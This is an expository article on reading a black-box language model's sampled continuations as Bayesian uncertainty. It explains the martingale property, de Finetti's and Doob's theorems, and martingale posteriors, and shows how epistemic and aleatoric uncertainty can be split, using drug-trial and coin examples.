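# Bayesian interpretation of a black-box language model's uncertainty from sampled continuations

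## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program that draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the step produces a continuation, and two runs on the same prompt usually produce different continuations. Users can observe this variation even when the model is a black box, which means they can send prompts and read the output but can't examine the weights (the numbers set by training). Bayesian inference represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises the distribution as data arrive. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argued that this account of uncertainty extends to the output of a black-box language model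 if the model's predictions satisfy a coherence condition called the martingale property. They tested several models and found that these violated the condition.

### A half-finished drug trial

One example is a drug company testing a new headache medicine. The company plans a trial with 100 patients, 50 on the medicine and 50 on ibuprofen, and records whether each patient is free of symptoms four hours after treatment. Halfway through, it has 50 records and must decide whether to stop early. It puts these records into the prompt of a language model. The model's training text may have included useful background on clinical trials and ibuprofen. The model generates an outcome for patient 51, then one for patient 52 given the previous 51 records, and so on up to patient 100.

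A path is a sequence of imagined data points, each of which the model samples given the prompt and the points before it. The path's length, m, is called the horizon, and n is the number of real data points in the prompt. In the trial, both are 50. The company samples many paths, each a hypothetical completion of the trial, and continues the real trial if the new medicine does well enough against ibuprofen on average across the paths.

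Testing on real patients costs money, so the company also wants to know how much the other 50 real outcomes would reduce its uncertainty. It cannot read this directly from the variation among the paths, because part of that variation is the luck of individual patients. Even if the company knew that both medicines worked for exactly half of all patients, the gap between two groups of 25 imagined patients would still vary from path to path, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Any variation beyond that would come from not knowing the success rates, and only this excess is relevant to what the company could learn.

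### Bayesian terms, with a coin

The language model in the trial uses in-context learning, which means it predicts from examples in its prompt while its weights stay unchanged. In Falck and colleagues' coin version, the prompt describes a coin that lands 1 with an unknown probability and lists some tosses, and the model generates more tosses.

A Bayesian statistician approaches the same coin through a parameter θ, its unknown chance of heads. The prior is a distribution over θ before any data: someone who has never seen the coin tossed might hold every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the data for a given θ, so that a coin with θ = 0.7 produces heads, heads, tails with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product to give the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data; seven heads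 in ten tosses make values near 0.7 more plausible and all but exclude values near 0.1. Averaging the predictions of every θ, weighted by the posterior, gives the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(z_{n+1}\mid z_{1:n})=\int p(z_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid z_{1:n})\,d\theta$$

Here $z_{1:n}$ stands for the n data points so far and π for the distribution over θ. With a flat prior and seven heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3.

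A language model's one-step predictive distribution, meaning its probabilities for the next data point given everything in the prompt, corresponds to the left-hand side. The model provides no stated prior, likelihood or θ that anyone could read off as the right-hand side.

The remaining term, exchangeability, means that a sequence's joint probability does not depend on the order of its items. If coin flips are exchangeable, for example, heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. The trial's design makes the patients exchangeable, since it does not matter who was treated first. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, point out that exchangeability applies to whole data points and not to tokens. Reordering the patients should not change the joint probability, but shuffling the words within one patient's record would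 make it nonsense.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of predictive uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain even with unlimited such data.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B always lands the same way, but nobody knows which. Each has a 50 percent chance of heads on its next toss, so the one-step predictions are identical. A player gets ten tosses, chooses a coin for each, and tries to get as many heads as possible. The player should toss B first. If it lands heads, the player keeps tossing it and gets ten heads. If it lands tails, the player switches to A and expects 4.5 heads from the remaining nine tosses. This plan averages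 7.25 heads, compared with 5 for always tossing A, but a player who considered only next-toss probabilities would have no reason to choose it.

Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, puts numbers on the two parts. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, give the standard decomposition, which for a next outcome y and data D reads

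$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid D)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\,H[p(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, is how much learning θ would lower the entropy of y on average. Coins A and B each have one bit of total uncertainty, all aleatoric for A and all epistemic for B. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the total is 0.92 bits, of which 0.86 are aleatoric and only 0.06 epistemic. Yet θ is still poorly known, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. Whether more data is worth collecting therefore depends on what one wants to predict. More tosses would hardly improve a guess about the next toss, but they would improve an estimate of the coin's bias a good deal. The drug company's problem is more like estimating the bias, since the company cares about success rates and not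 about patient 51.

How much the company would gain also depends on the population it has in mind. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, trace all statistical uncertainty about a parameter to missing observations, because anyone who had observed the complete population would know the parameter. The other 50 outcomes remove all the uncertainty if the population is the 100 patients in the trial, but only some of it if the population is everyone who might ever take the medicine. In ordinary Bayesian models the posterior standard deviation is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so going from 50 patients to 100 would cut it by about 30 percent.

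Falck and colleagues note that adding more patients does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but recording something new about each patient, such as a genetic predisposition, might. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, add that, in practice, when a decision-maker can collect only a certain number of real observations, any uncertainty that would remain after collecting them is effectively irreducible, however it is classified in theory.

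Some researchers find the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" too coarse. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that machine-learning papers use the two words for many distinct quantities. It proposes deriving the reducible part of uncertainty from a loss function, a method of learning from data and a policy for collecting it. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) calls for a third category for uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the domain of the data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2025) treats the boundary between the two as relative to a model of the situation. For example, a coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it will land.

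*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the sharpest objection, a counterexample that can be adapted to the drug trial. In this version, every patient is an adult, and the medicine either always works in children or never does, with even odds and no connection to how it works in adults. The company asks whether it will work in a child. The entropy formula classes the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, but treating more adults would not reduce it, while treating a single child would remove it. The measure therefore disagrees with the definitions above, because they include the words "of the same kind". Falck and colleagues' original trial avoids this problem because the 50 missing patients come from the same population as the 50 observed, but the problem remains when a prompt lists one sort of case and asks about another.

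### Uncertainty about the patients and uncertainty about the weights

Machine-learning researchers often use "epistemic" for ignorance about the right values of a model's weights, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe as the conventional focus. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares methods that address this kind of uncertainty by adding a small set of adjustable weights to a frozen language model and inferring a posterior over those weights from a fine-tuning dataset. In a related usage, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as the degree to which training data inform the model about a particular prediction.

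Falck and colleagues' claim is about the population that the prompt describes. In the trial, θ is the success rates of the two medicines, and the data are the patient records. The weights are the same on every path, and only the imagined patients differ. Jayasekera and colleagues use one symbol for the fixed weights and another for the implicit parameter of the task in the prompt.

The two uncertainties can change independently. Adding fifty patients to the prompt would narrow the range of plausible success rates without changing the model's weights. Retraining the model on different medical texts could change its prediction for every patient, even if the prompt contained the same outcomes. So a narrow distribution over success rates is not evidence that a differently trained model would agree.

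### The claim in its exact form

The martingale property requires that, given the data so far, the model assign the same distribution to the next data point as to any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for all } n,k>0 \text{ and all values } z$$

In the trial, the company could ask the model for the probability that patient 51 recovers. It could also have the model generate patients 51 to 99 first and then ask about patient 100, with the same treatment and characteristics. The second answer will vary with the patients generated, but its average over all possible sequences of generated patients must equal the first answer, because generated patients carry no information from the world. If conditioning on its own output shifts a model's prediction on average, the model has, as Falck and colleagues put it, created new knowledge where there is none.

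If the property holds, a convergence theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that the model's predictions along each path converge to a limit, which Falck and colleagues write as θ∞. The limit varies between paths, and its distribution given the real data is the martingale posterior. The one-step prediction is then an average over θ∞, with the same form as the posterior predictive formula above. The spread of θ∞ is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the randomness that remains once θ∞ is given is the aleatoric part. Falck and colleagues conclude that this decomposition is "established by the same foundations as in Bayesian inference", and that one can construct the martingale posterior "solely using path samples", without a prior, a likelihood or access to the weights.

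Paths are essential because a thousand separate samples of a single toss look alike for coins A and B. Samples of two successive tosses tell the coins apart, since B's second toss repeats its first. The limit is defined for an infinite path, so any real computation stops early and approximates it.

"The same foundations" is also a weaker claim than "the model is Bayesian". Every exchangeable model has the martingale property, but the converse is false. For data like the patient records, only exchangeability makes a model equivalent to one with a prior and a likelihood.

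The larger uncertainty is whether a language model meets the condition. Fong and colleagues, who introduced the martingale posterior, had in mind statisticians who would construct a prediction rule to guarantee convergence. Language models aren't designed to have this property, and the usual architecture doesn't enforce it, so only measurement can establish whether a given model has it. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and three generations of GPT on simulated coin tosses, simulated measurements and short patient records. The condition mostly held on short paths of coin tosses, but the tests also found clear violations, including on longer paths of the same tosses. They conclude that the drug company should not trust the model's completed trials. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and a newer or specially trained one might pass. When a model fails, its paths still vary and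 a program can still compute two numbers from them, but the argument gives no grounds for calling those numbers epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

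## How predictions alone can imply a hidden parameter

A language model supplies probabilities for the next data point but doesn't supply a parameter. Theorems by Bruno de Finetti and Joseph Doob describe when such probabilities still imply one. De Finetti's theorem assumes exchangeability, and Doob's assumes the weaker martingale property.

One-step predictions are a complete probability model by themselves. Multiplying them gives the probability of any finite sequence,

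$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_1)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)\cdots p(z_n\mid z_{1:n-1}),$$

and a result called the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends this to infinite sequences. A forecaster can therefore choose any rule that turns past data into a next prediction, and skip the prior. The freedom has a price, as Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) note in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*: finding a good rule directly may be as difficult as choosing a prior.

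### A coin rule without a parameter

Take the following rule for a coin. After n tosses with h heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$p_n=\frac{1+h}{2+n}.$$

After three heads in four tosses, the rule gives a probability of 4/6, or 2/3, that the next toss is heads. The rule contains no θ, and a Pólya urn reproduces it. The urn starts with one white ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If white stands for heads, then after three white draws and one red the urn holds four white balls and two red ones, so the probability of drawing white next is also 4/6.

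The order of the draws makes no difference to their joint probability. Heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. For any particular sequence with h heads in n tosses, the urn gives

$$\frac{h!\,(n-h)!}{(n+1)!}=\int_0^1\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that a Bayesian with a flat prior over θ would assign to the same sequence. So although the urn's proportions change with every draw, it produces each sequence with the same probability as a coin whose fixed bias was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and no amount of output could distinguish the two.

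### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that this holds for every infinite exchangeable sequence. The share of each outcome settles to a limit, which varies from one run to another, and the joint probability is an average over independent draws:

$$p(z_{1:n})=\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\quad\text{for every } n.$$

For a coin, θ is the limiting share of heads. For richer data, θ may have to represent a whole distribution over outcomes. The prior π is the distribution of that limit, and it is unique, so anyone who chooses an exchangeable prediction rule also chooses a prior, even if unintentionally. Sometimes the form of the rule is enough to identify the prior. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) reviews a theorem for exchangeable coin tosses. If the prediction is a linear function of the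 share of heads at every n, the prior must belong to the Beta family, which includes the flat prior.

The theorem applies even if nature did not draw θ from π. Fortini and Petrone give the example of a person drawing from an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown to them. The prior expresses how the person uses the information in the draws, even though nobody sampled the composition from it. Likewise, a parameter recovered from a language model's predictions would be a fact about those predictions, and it might or might not match anything about the patients in a trial.

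The sequence must also be infinite, because a finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of independent draws. Suppose someone draws both balls, without replacement, from an urn with one white and one red ball. White-red and red-white are equally probable, so the pair is exchangeable. But each draw rules out the same colour on the other. A mixture of independent draws cannot produce this, because learning one outcome either makes the same outcome more probable on the other draw or leaves its probability unchanged.

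Fortini and Petrone state two requirements for a prediction rule to be exchangeable. Its predictions must not depend on the order of the past data, and the joint probability of the next two points must stay the same when they swap places. For example, after three heads in four tosses, the coin rule gives heads then tails a probability of 2/3 × 2/7 = 4/21, and tails then heads a probability of 1/3 × 4/7 = 4/21.

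### The martingale property, one toss at a time

The same situation illustrates the weaker condition. The present prediction is 2/3. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{14}{21}=\tfrac23.$$

The prediction will change, but its expected value after the change equals its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

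This is the same condition as the one that Falck and colleagues impose on later data points. The probability that toss n+2 is heads, given the first n tosses, is the average of the prediction $p_{n+1}$ over the two possible outcomes of toss n+1. Requiring tosses n+1 and n+2 to have the same distribution is therefore the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{n+1}\mid z_{1:n}]=p_n,$$

and applying the argument repeatedly extends it to every later toss.

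Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004) made the first systematic study of sequences with this property, in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, and named them "conditionally identically distributed". In one of their examples, the number of balls added to a Pólya urn changes over time. Suppose the person adds one ball after the first draw and two after the second. The expected share of white balls still never changes, because the chance of drawing each colour equals its current share. But white, white, red now has probability 1/15, while red, white, white has probability 1/10, so the sequence is not exchangeable even though it has the martingale property.

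Such a sequence is not stationary. In a stationary sequence, a stretch of data has the same joint probability wherever it begins. Olav Kallenberg proved that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is stationary and has the martingale property. When a forecaster gives up stationarity but keeps the martingale property, Fortini and Petrone interpret this as an assumption that something evolves over time.

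The difference between the martingale property and exchangeability is even simpler to see with coin tosses. The probability of heads then tails is the probability that the next toss is heads minus the probability of two heads. The probability of tails then heads is the probability that the toss after next is heads, again minus the probability of two heads. The two orders are therefore equally likely exactly when both tosses have the same chance of heads, which is what the martingale property requires for a coin. Exchangeability also requires that the order of past tosses not affect the predictions.

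### Doob's theorem and the limit

Predictions that form a martingale settle toward a limit. If a model's probability of heads kept swinging below 0.4 and back above 0.6 forever, a gambler could buy a share priced at that probability each time it fell to 0.4 or below, sell it at 0.6 or above, and gain at least 0.2 on each round trip. The gambler could lose at most 0.4, on a final share whose price never recovered. But the expected profit from trading a martingale is zero, so the expected number of round trips is at most two. The same reasoning applies to any pair of levels. This leads to Doob's convergence theorem, which states that a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as every probability does, converges with probability 1.

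The limit is θ∞. The present prediction equals the expected prediction after one more toss, after a hundred and after a million, and because probabilities are bounded the equality survives in the limit: $p_n=\mathbb{E}[\theta_\infty\mid z_{1:n}]$. Written out for any kind of data point, this can stand beside the ordinary Bayesian formula:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{martingale:}\quad p(z_{n+1}\mid z_{1:n})&=\int p_{\theta_\infty}(z_{n+1})\;p(\theta_\infty\mid z_{1:n})\,d\theta_\infty\\ \text{Bayesian:}\quad p(z_{n+1}\mid z_{1:n})&=\int p(z_{n+1}\mid\theta)\;\pi(\theta\mid z_{1:n})\,d\theta\end{aligned}$$

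Falck and colleagues conclude from the resemblance that θ∞ and θ are interchangeable for prediction. Doob showed in 1949 that, under mild technical conditions, the two are identical if the predictions come from a prior and a likelihood. For the coin rule after three heads in four tosses, θ∞ has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.18, which match those of the posterior from a flat prior.

In the Bayesian argument, the data points are independent given θ, so the formula extends to pairs, triples and whole trials. For example, the probability of two heads in a row is the average of θ², and for the coin rule both equal 10/21. The martingale property guarantees the formula only for one future point at a time, not for the joint behaviour of the next several points.

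### Two ways to split the uncertainty

Once the prediction is an average over θ∞, standard identities divide its uncertainty. For a coin, the law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{p_n(1-p_n)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_\infty(1-\theta_\infty)\mid z_{1:n}]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_\infty\mid z_{1:n})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

After three heads in four tosses, the total variance of 0.222 splits into 0.190 aleatoric and 0.032 epistemic. The entropy decomposition also holds with θ∞ in place of θ, and it splits the total of 0.92 bits into 0.81 aleatoric and 0.11 epistemic. Seven heads in ten tosses give the same prediction of 2/3, and so the same totals, but the epistemic variance is only 0.017.

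The epistemic variance also measures how far the prediction is likely to move before it converges. Each change in a martingale has mean zero given everything before it, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the limit. From 2/3, the step to 5/7 or 4/7 contributes 0.0045, and all later steps together contribute the other 0.027. A model whose predictions would hardly change along any sequence of its own samples has almost no epistemic uncertainty by this definition, even if the predictions are stable because it ignores data rather than because it is well informed. In the extreme case, a rule that gives heads a probability of 1/2 after any data is exchangeable and converges at once, and its uncertainty is entirely aleatoric.

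The identities hold for any θ∞ whose mean is the current prediction, so they can't show that the labels suit the real coin. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) states that in the Bayesian version, the mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

### Missing data in place of a prior

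Fong and colleagues (2021, journal version 2023) turned Doob's theorem, which he had used to study existing Bayesian models, into a method for building new ones. A statistician starts with predictions instead of a prior, uses them to fill in the missing observations, and calculates the quantity of interest from the completed data. Repeating this with new random draws gives a distribution for the quantity. This distribution approaches the martingale posterior as the number of observations filled in each time grows.

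Fong and colleagues checked the method on an example with a known answer. The data are ten numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a true mean of 2, and the prior on the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior centred on 1.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.30. They instead sampled 1,000 further observations one at a time, updating the prediction after each, and recorded the final estimate of the mean. Repeated runs settled near different values, and the spread of those values closely matched the exact posterior.

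The quantity of interest can be whatever minimises an average loss over the population, even if it isn't a parameter of any model. Squared error gives the mean, and absolute error gives the median. In the drug trial, the quantity could be the difference between two success rates. When the population is finite, as with 100 patients, the path ends at the last patient, so no limit is needed. Fong and colleagues mention interim monitoring of clinical trials as an earlier use of this finite version.

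They acknowledge that choosing a prediction rule still involves judgement, but consider it no more subjective than choosing a likelihood. Their simplest rule samples each new observation from the data so far, real and imagined, with equal probability for every entry. This gives the Bayesian bootstrap, which differs from the ordinary bootstrap in adding each new draw to the pool. After three heads in four tosses, this rule predicts heads with probability 3/4, while the flat-prior rule gives 2/3. After four heads in four, it predicts heads with certainty on every later toss and so leaves no uncertainty of either kind, while the flat-prior rule gives 5/6. The flat-prior rule stays uncertain because its Pólya urn starts with one white and one red ball, which act as a prior.

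Fong and colleagues require a rule's predictions to converge to a random distribution, and the average of that distribution to equal the current prediction. Any rule with the martingale property meets both requirements.

### Three conditions and what each one gives

It is possible to have the convergence without the correct average, which leaves three levels of coherence:

| Condition on the predictions | What follows | Example with a coin |
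|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | A prior and a likelihood exist, and they account for all joint predictions | The Pólya urn |
| Martingale | A limit exists and its mean is the present prediction | An urn with a changing number of added balls |
| Convergent only | A limit exists, but its mean may differ from the present prediction | The coin rule with one stray head |

In the last example, a model follows the coin rule on real tosses but adds one spurious head to its tally the first time it generates a toss itself. After three heads in four real tosses, it predicts 2/3. After its own first toss, it predicts 3/4 or 5/8, which average 17/24, or 0.71. From then on it follows the coin rule, so every path converges and the limits have an ordinary spread around 0.71. But the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the uncertainty of a prediction of 0.71, not of the model's actual prediction of 2/3.

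Several useful prediction methods have small violations of this kind. To accommodate them, Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, let the distribution of the next point differ from that of the point after it by ξₙ, the largest difference in the probability of any event. They prove that if the expected sum of the ξₙ is finite, the predictions still converge, and points far along the path behave like an exchangeable sequence. The result covers kernel estimators, which place a small bump of probability on each past observation, and an online version of the random forest. The sum of the remaining ξₙ also limits how far the mean of θ∞ can be from the present prediction. The stray head violates the condition once, by 1/24, and shifts the mean by the same amount. A bias of 0.001 at every step would have an infinite sum, so the theorem would not apply.

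A prediction rule outside the martingale class can still come close to a Bayesian answer. Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Variational predictive resampling*, start with a known prior and likelihood but sample imagined data from an easily computed approximation to the Bayesian prediction, which they refit after each draw. The approximation treats the parameters as independent even when the data make them dependent. In a normal model with correlated measurements, the approximation's own error, measured by a standard divergence from the true posterior, doesn't disappear however much data arrive. The distribution they recover from the imagined data has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of observations. The example is favourable because they know the target posterior and can prove that the refitted predictions stay near the right ones, whereas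 nobody has such a proof for a general-purpose language model.

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) go further in *TabMGP*, generating paths with TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on synthetic tables to imitate Bayesian predictions. On inspection, TabPFN appears to violate both the martingale property and Battiston and Cappello's relaxed condition. Its predictions don't depend on the order of the rows, so it has the symmetry in past data that exchangeability requires, but this evidently doesn't guarantee exchangeability's other requirements. The estimates along its paths nevertheless stabilised, and the resulting intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Ng and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary, and that "martingale posterior" is something of a misnomer. They did not use a language model because its predictions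 change with the order of the examples and its training aims at predicting text.

Their conclusion about the existence of a limit is correct, but the decomposition in Falck and colleagues' argument requires more because it divides the uncertainty in the model's current prediction. If the current prediction is always the mean of the limit, whatever the data so far, then the expected next prediction equals the current one, which is the martingale property. A model without this property can therefore still give a useful interval for a success rate, but it cannot give an exact split of the uncertainty in every one-step prediction.

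### A martingale that makes all uncertainty epistemic

Falck and colleagues say that the split rests on "the same foundations" as Bayesian inference. One way to test the phrase is to look for a rule that has the martingale property and divides uncertainty absurdly. Let a model predict heads with probability p, and after each toss z (1 for heads, 0 for tails) let it replace p by

$$p'=0.9\,p+0.1\,z.$$

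1. The expected value of z is p, so the expected value of p′ is 0.9p + 0.1p = p, and the martingale property holds.
2. By Doob's theorem p converges, so the step p′ − p = 0.1(z − p) shrinks to zero, and since z is always 0 or 1, p must converge to 0 or 1.

Along every path, the model's imagined coin eventually lands the same way forever. If the present prediction is 2/3, two-thirds of the paths end in unbroken heads and one-third in unbroken tails. Once the limit is known, no randomness remains, so the aleatoric part is zero and all of the variance (0.222) or entropy (0.92 bits) is epistemic. Under the decomposition, the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, and the only uncertainty is about which it is.

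Each imagined toss lowers the expected value of p(1 − p) by one percent, so the share of the variance that counts as epistemic rises gradually, from about 40 percent after 50 tosses to 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. The share a user estimates from finite paths would therefore depend heavily on their length.

If the same model is given tosses of a real, fair coin, its prediction keeps varying around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, however many tosses there are, because each new toss carries a tenth of the weight. The supposedly reducible uncertainty doesn't fall. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, which covers the sequences that the model itself would generate. Almost all of those end in a constant run, so an endless record of fair tosses has probability zero under this model.

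Falck and colleagues' paper notes that the martingale property can make imagined data exchangeable as the number of real observations grows, but the result behind this applies only to data that are typical of the model. For example, on tosses of a fair coin, the recency-weighted model is as far from exchangeable after a million observations as after a hundred.

The model lacks de Finetti's foundation. Starting from p = 2/3, it gives two heads in a row a probability of 2/3 × 0.7, or 0.47. If the next tosses were independent draws given θ∞, that probability would be the average of θ∞², which is 0.67. The limit describes the path's long-run behavior and has little to do with the next few tosses. Doob's foundation still holds, since the limit exists and has the right mean, but that is not enough to give "epistemic" and "aleatoric" their usual meanings.

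Whether any aleatoric uncertainty survives in the limit depends on how quickly new data lose their influence. Suppose the weight on the newest toss at step i is wᵢ instead of a constant 0.1. The martingale property holds for any such weights fixed in advance, and each step multiplies the expected value of p(1 − p) by 1 − wᵢ². Some aleatoric uncertainty therefore survives only if the squares of the weights have a finite sum. The coin rule meets this condition because its weights fall roughly as 1/n, but a constant weight does not, however small it is. Fortini and Petrone observe that the updates of well-behaved rules generally shrink at the rate 1/n, but they also warn that very small updates can mean that a rule learns poorly.

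Researchers have fitted a similar rule to language models. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several small open models a sequence of 100 coin tosses, with a 75 percent chance of heads for the first 50 and a 25 percent chance for the rest. They compared the models' predictions with a Bayesian tally that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1, but values below 1, which give recent tosses more weight, fitted better and in some cases almost perfectly. If γ is 0.9, the total count settles at 10 and the update becomes exactly 0.9p + 0.1z.

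The fit doesn't prove that these models would treat a coin with a fixed bias the same way. The coin's bias changed during the experiment, which makes some forgetting sensible, and Gupta and colleagues supplied the tosses instead of letting the models generate them. Models also depart from the coin rule in ways other than forgetting. *BayesBench* (2026) uses the flat-prior formula as its reference for 100 tosses of coins with fixed biases, and reports that smaller models often stay too close to 1/2 while larger ones frequently push their predictions toward 0 or 1.

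A user can detect the recency-weighted rule by reordering the real data. Starting from 1/2, five heads followed by five tails bring the predicted probability of heads to 0.42, and five tails followed by five heads bring it to 0.58. The flat-prior rule gives 0.5 in both cases. Testing the martingale property doesn't reveal the recency-weighted rule, because the rule satisfies it exactly. Swapping the next two imagined tosses doesn't reveal it either, because for a coin that is the same test.

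## Separating the two kinds of uncertainty with sampled sequences

A user can draw only finitely many samples of finite length from a black-box model, either as separate answers to one prompt or as paths. Only paths contain the information needed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the raw spread of short paths can be too wide or too narrow by a factor of nearly two.

### Two coins with the same next toss

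Take two coins that nobody has tossed yet. One is certainly fair. The other is unfamiliar, and its chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the next toss. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin, but for the unfamiliar coin it is the average of θ²:

$$\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta=\tfrac13.$$

It is higher because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. The size of the difference gives the split. A single toss of either coin has a variance of 1/4, and for the unfamiliar coin this divides into

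$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]-\mathbb{E}[\theta]^2=\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}}_{\text{epistemic}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta]-\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

For the fair coin, the entire variance of 1/4 is aleatoric. If uncertainty is measured as entropy instead, each coin has one bit in total, of which 0.28 bits are epistemic for the unfamiliar coin and none for the fair one.

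Separate replies to one prompt can't distinguish these coins, just as they couldn't distinguish coins A and B. For either coin, each reply is an independent draw with a 1/2 chance of heads. Two replies both show heads with probability 1/4, even for the unfamiliar coin, because neither reply was in the prompt when the model generated the other. For the unfamiliar coin, the probability of two heads is 1/3 only when the model generates the second toss after its own first. Falck and colleagues make the same point in general terms: the distribution of θ∞ is determined by paths, not by samples of a single step.

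Researchers had noticed the problem in other kinds of model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes epistemic uncertainty as "averaged out" in the posterior predictive distribution. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares an agent who is sure that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time with one who thinks it has either two heads (with probability 2/3) or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1 in 3. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the idea to image classifiers. If a network gives two labels equal probability, the image may be ambiguous or the network may have seen too little data, and only its joint prediction for two labels of the same image can distinguish these cases. If learning the first label would make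 the network certain of the second, more data could resolve the uncertainty.

### What separate answers measure

Many popular uncertainty measures for language models compare several answers sampled separately for the same question. Semantic entropy, from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Two answers go in the same group if a smaller language model finds that each implies the other. The grouping prevents "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as disagreement.

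Semantic entropy in its original form needs the model's token probabilities. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, developed measures that need only text. They score the similarity of every pair of answers, either by the share of words in common or with a model that judges implication, and turn the scores into an effective number of meanings. In their example, a model that must name the city whose patron god was Zeus answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth", which makes two meanings. To allow for partial similarity, they treat the answers as points in a network and calculate

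$$U=\sum_{k}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k),$$

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix whose small eigenvalues indicate clusters. If any two answers either match completely or not at all, U is the number of distinct meanings. For two answers with similarity a, it is 2/(1 + a), so a similarity of 0.5 counts as 1.33 meanings.

These scores are all functions of independent draws from one predictive distribution, so by the argument about the coins, they measure total uncertainty. Lin and colleagues say this too, and note that some questions have more than one legitimate answer. For example, the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win, as of 2023, could be dated to 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. They add that if a set of questions is about equally open-ended, ranking them by total uncertainty should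 also roughly rank them by epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable because the aleatoric part is then nearly constant, but it no longer holds when some questions are much vaguer than others. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, reports that measures of total uncertainty become considerably less reliable when users' questions are ambiguous.

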